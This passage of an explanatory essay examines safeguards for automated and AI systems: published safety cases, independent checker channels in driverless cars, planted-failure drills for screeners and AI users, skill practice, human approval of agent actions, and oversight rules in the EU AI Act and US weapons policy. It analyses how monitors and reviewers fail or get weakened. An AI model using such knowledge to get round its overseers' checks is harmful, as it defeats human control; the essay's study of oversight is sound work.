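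The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said which parts of Google would use the model. It also had not said what would make the argument expire, although its developers were working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the argument, the model lacked. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to its internal documents, which may answer some of these points. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, which matters because a published argument is a safeguard only if someone can refuse the handover when the argument fails.

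### A separate device that can stop the harm

A safeguard that doesn't share the system's faults can limit the harm even when the safety argument is wrong. Suppose a system fails dangerously on one demand in 10,000, and a separate device misses one in 100 of those failures. If the two fail independently, harm results about once in a million demands. Neither rate is a very strict requirement. By the rule of three, 300 realistic tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the device misses no more than one failure in 100.

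The calculated risk rises sharply if the system and the device can fail for the same reason. If one in ten of the system's failures has a cause that also disables the device, harm results about once in 92,000 demands, eleven times as often. This could happen if both relied on the same sensor, as the three alarms at Buncefield did. A device that works on a different principle, such as the circuits that kept the Therac-20's beam off, is less likely than a second copy of the software to fail for the same reason as the system.

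Salako and Muhammad describe a design for driverless cars in which one channel plans the driving and a second checks the plan. If the second channel rejects the plan, the car can switch to a third, which brings it to a safer state. The checker can be much simpler than the planner. In a mine or a factory, it may only need to detect a fixed obstacle and brake, and Bishop and colleagues think such a function could be simple enough to have a high probability of containing no dangerous faults. They don't expect this in city traffic, where danger can be hard to recognise and braking isn't always the right response.

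Nobody can measure a checker's effectiveness separately from the car it protects. A checker that catches 99% of one planner's mistakes may catch only half of another's, because the two planners make different mistakes. An update to the planner can therefore make the checker less effective, even if the checker itself hasn't changed.

It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard was right to act. If a checker brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model. If a safeguard often acts needlessly, people will be tempted to weaken it, as Uber did when it added a delay to its software's emergency braking.

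### Planting failures to see who notices

An organisation can test a person who serves as a safeguard by inserting failures for them to catch. Airport security staff almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. At many airports, European rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

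Inserting false threats into X-ray images of baggage gives a count of threats that screeners should have noticed but missed, which an ordinary track record does not. But the count is only useful if the false threats look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from a European airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of the images of bags.

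Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the false threats and missed 12%. In the worst case, they caught every unrealistic one because it looked odd, and their miss rate for the realistic ones was about 18%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, but they measured realism and did not test whether the method helps screeners find more real weapons.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar approach for AI advice called a *reliance drill*, in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the advice and sees whether the user rejects it. For example, a hospital might alter a suggested diagnosis, stop any doctor who accepts it before the patient comes to harm, and then explain the test. The mistake has to be one the doctor would have avoided without the AI, because otherwise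 accepting it shows only that the case was hard.

Drills can cause harm. A planted mistake might reach a patient during an emergency, and staff who expect tricks may start to reject good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues say that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for live drills and should use only separate training systems. The drills are still a proposal, and the closest existing practice is the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Drills also provide little information about one person unless they happen often. Someone who catches ten planted mistakes out of ten could still, at 95% confidence, be missing about a quarter of them.

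Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing an automated system fail during training helps. In 2008 Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although participants generally still checked too little. The experiment was too small to show how many accidents such training might prevent, and the training's effect may fade after a few uneventful years.

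### Keeping people in practice

A person who notices a failure must still be able to do the work. One way to keep people in practice is to switch the automation off from time to time, which may also improve their monitoring. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, some participants monitored gauges without automation for ten minutes in the middle of a session. After the automation came back, they caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

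It matters which skills people practise. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An hour of hand-flying on a clear day probably does little for those mental skills.

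When the machine is better than the person, letting the person practice on real work means more mistakes. If the machine misses one dangerous fault in 10,000, the inspector misses one in 1,000, and the inspector does 5% of the inspections to stay in practice, together they will miss 14.5 of every 100,000 dangerous faults instead of 10. The extra misses may be worth accepting if the machine sometimes stops working altogether. Practicing on simulators avoids them, but only prepares people for the failures that the simulators' designers thought of.

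### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is probably the most common safeguard for AI systems, and it is weakest when the system is fast or hard to understand. If an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who spends 30 seconds on each will need more than eight hours to review them. If about eight of those actions can't be undone, the person could instead spend an hour on each of those. Approval is more useful when an organisation reserves it for irreversible actions, as long as the organisation can reliably identify them.

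Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if an army gives its analysts too little time to check the targets a computer suggests, the resulting deaths are due to the organisation's wrongful use of the system, not to automation bias. The organisation is the right place to put the responsibility, since training can't help an analyst who has only 20 seconds to check a target.

More time doesn't help if the reviewer has nothing to check. Lumbroso proposes that agents state, for each important choice, what would have changed it. An agent might report that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. That reason could be false, but a reviewer can check it by looking at the older file. Lumbroso's examples come mainly from his own projects and don't show that the practice prevents accidents.

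Removing the human supervisor altogether can be safer than relying on one. In 2013 Google tested a system that drove on motorways while an employee supervised. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters that employees had napped, put on make-up and used their phones. Google abandoned the idea, partly because people who have stopped paying attention can't safely take over at short notice. It concentrated instead on cars that would not need a person to take over.

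Reviewers also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did in Austin. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error in 100,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overrules it once in 100,000 decisions, with equally bad results. Together they make 1.7 dangerous errors per 100,000 decisions, so the system would be safer alone. If the system made one error in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would reduce the total from 100 to 71 per 100,000 decisions. The better the system, the more likely a reviewer's mistakes are to outweigh the errors the reviewer catches.

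This argument requires knowing what the system's error rate would be without the reviewer. Measuring that takes a log like the hospital pharmacist's and a check of which corrections were right. The reviewer may also do other jobs, such as noticing when the system faces a situation it was never meant for. An organisation can often keep someone for those jobs without asking them to approve every decision.

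### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. As Hunter and colleagues note, the Act also mentions the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system, and makers must enable overseers to stay aware of it.

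Making overseers aware that a system can err is a modest aim, since Skitka's students knew that their computer could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure how many they do catch, though a company could use reliance drills to find out. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps less if both are looking at the same misleading image. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

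The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, retesting after changes, and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. That exemption is understandable, but it seems to cover weapons much like Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003 with a crew in place.

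In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. Their statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification and does not define control. It rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but does not cover automating the warning of an attack or the list of recommended responses. A leader with a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation would still formally be making the decision.
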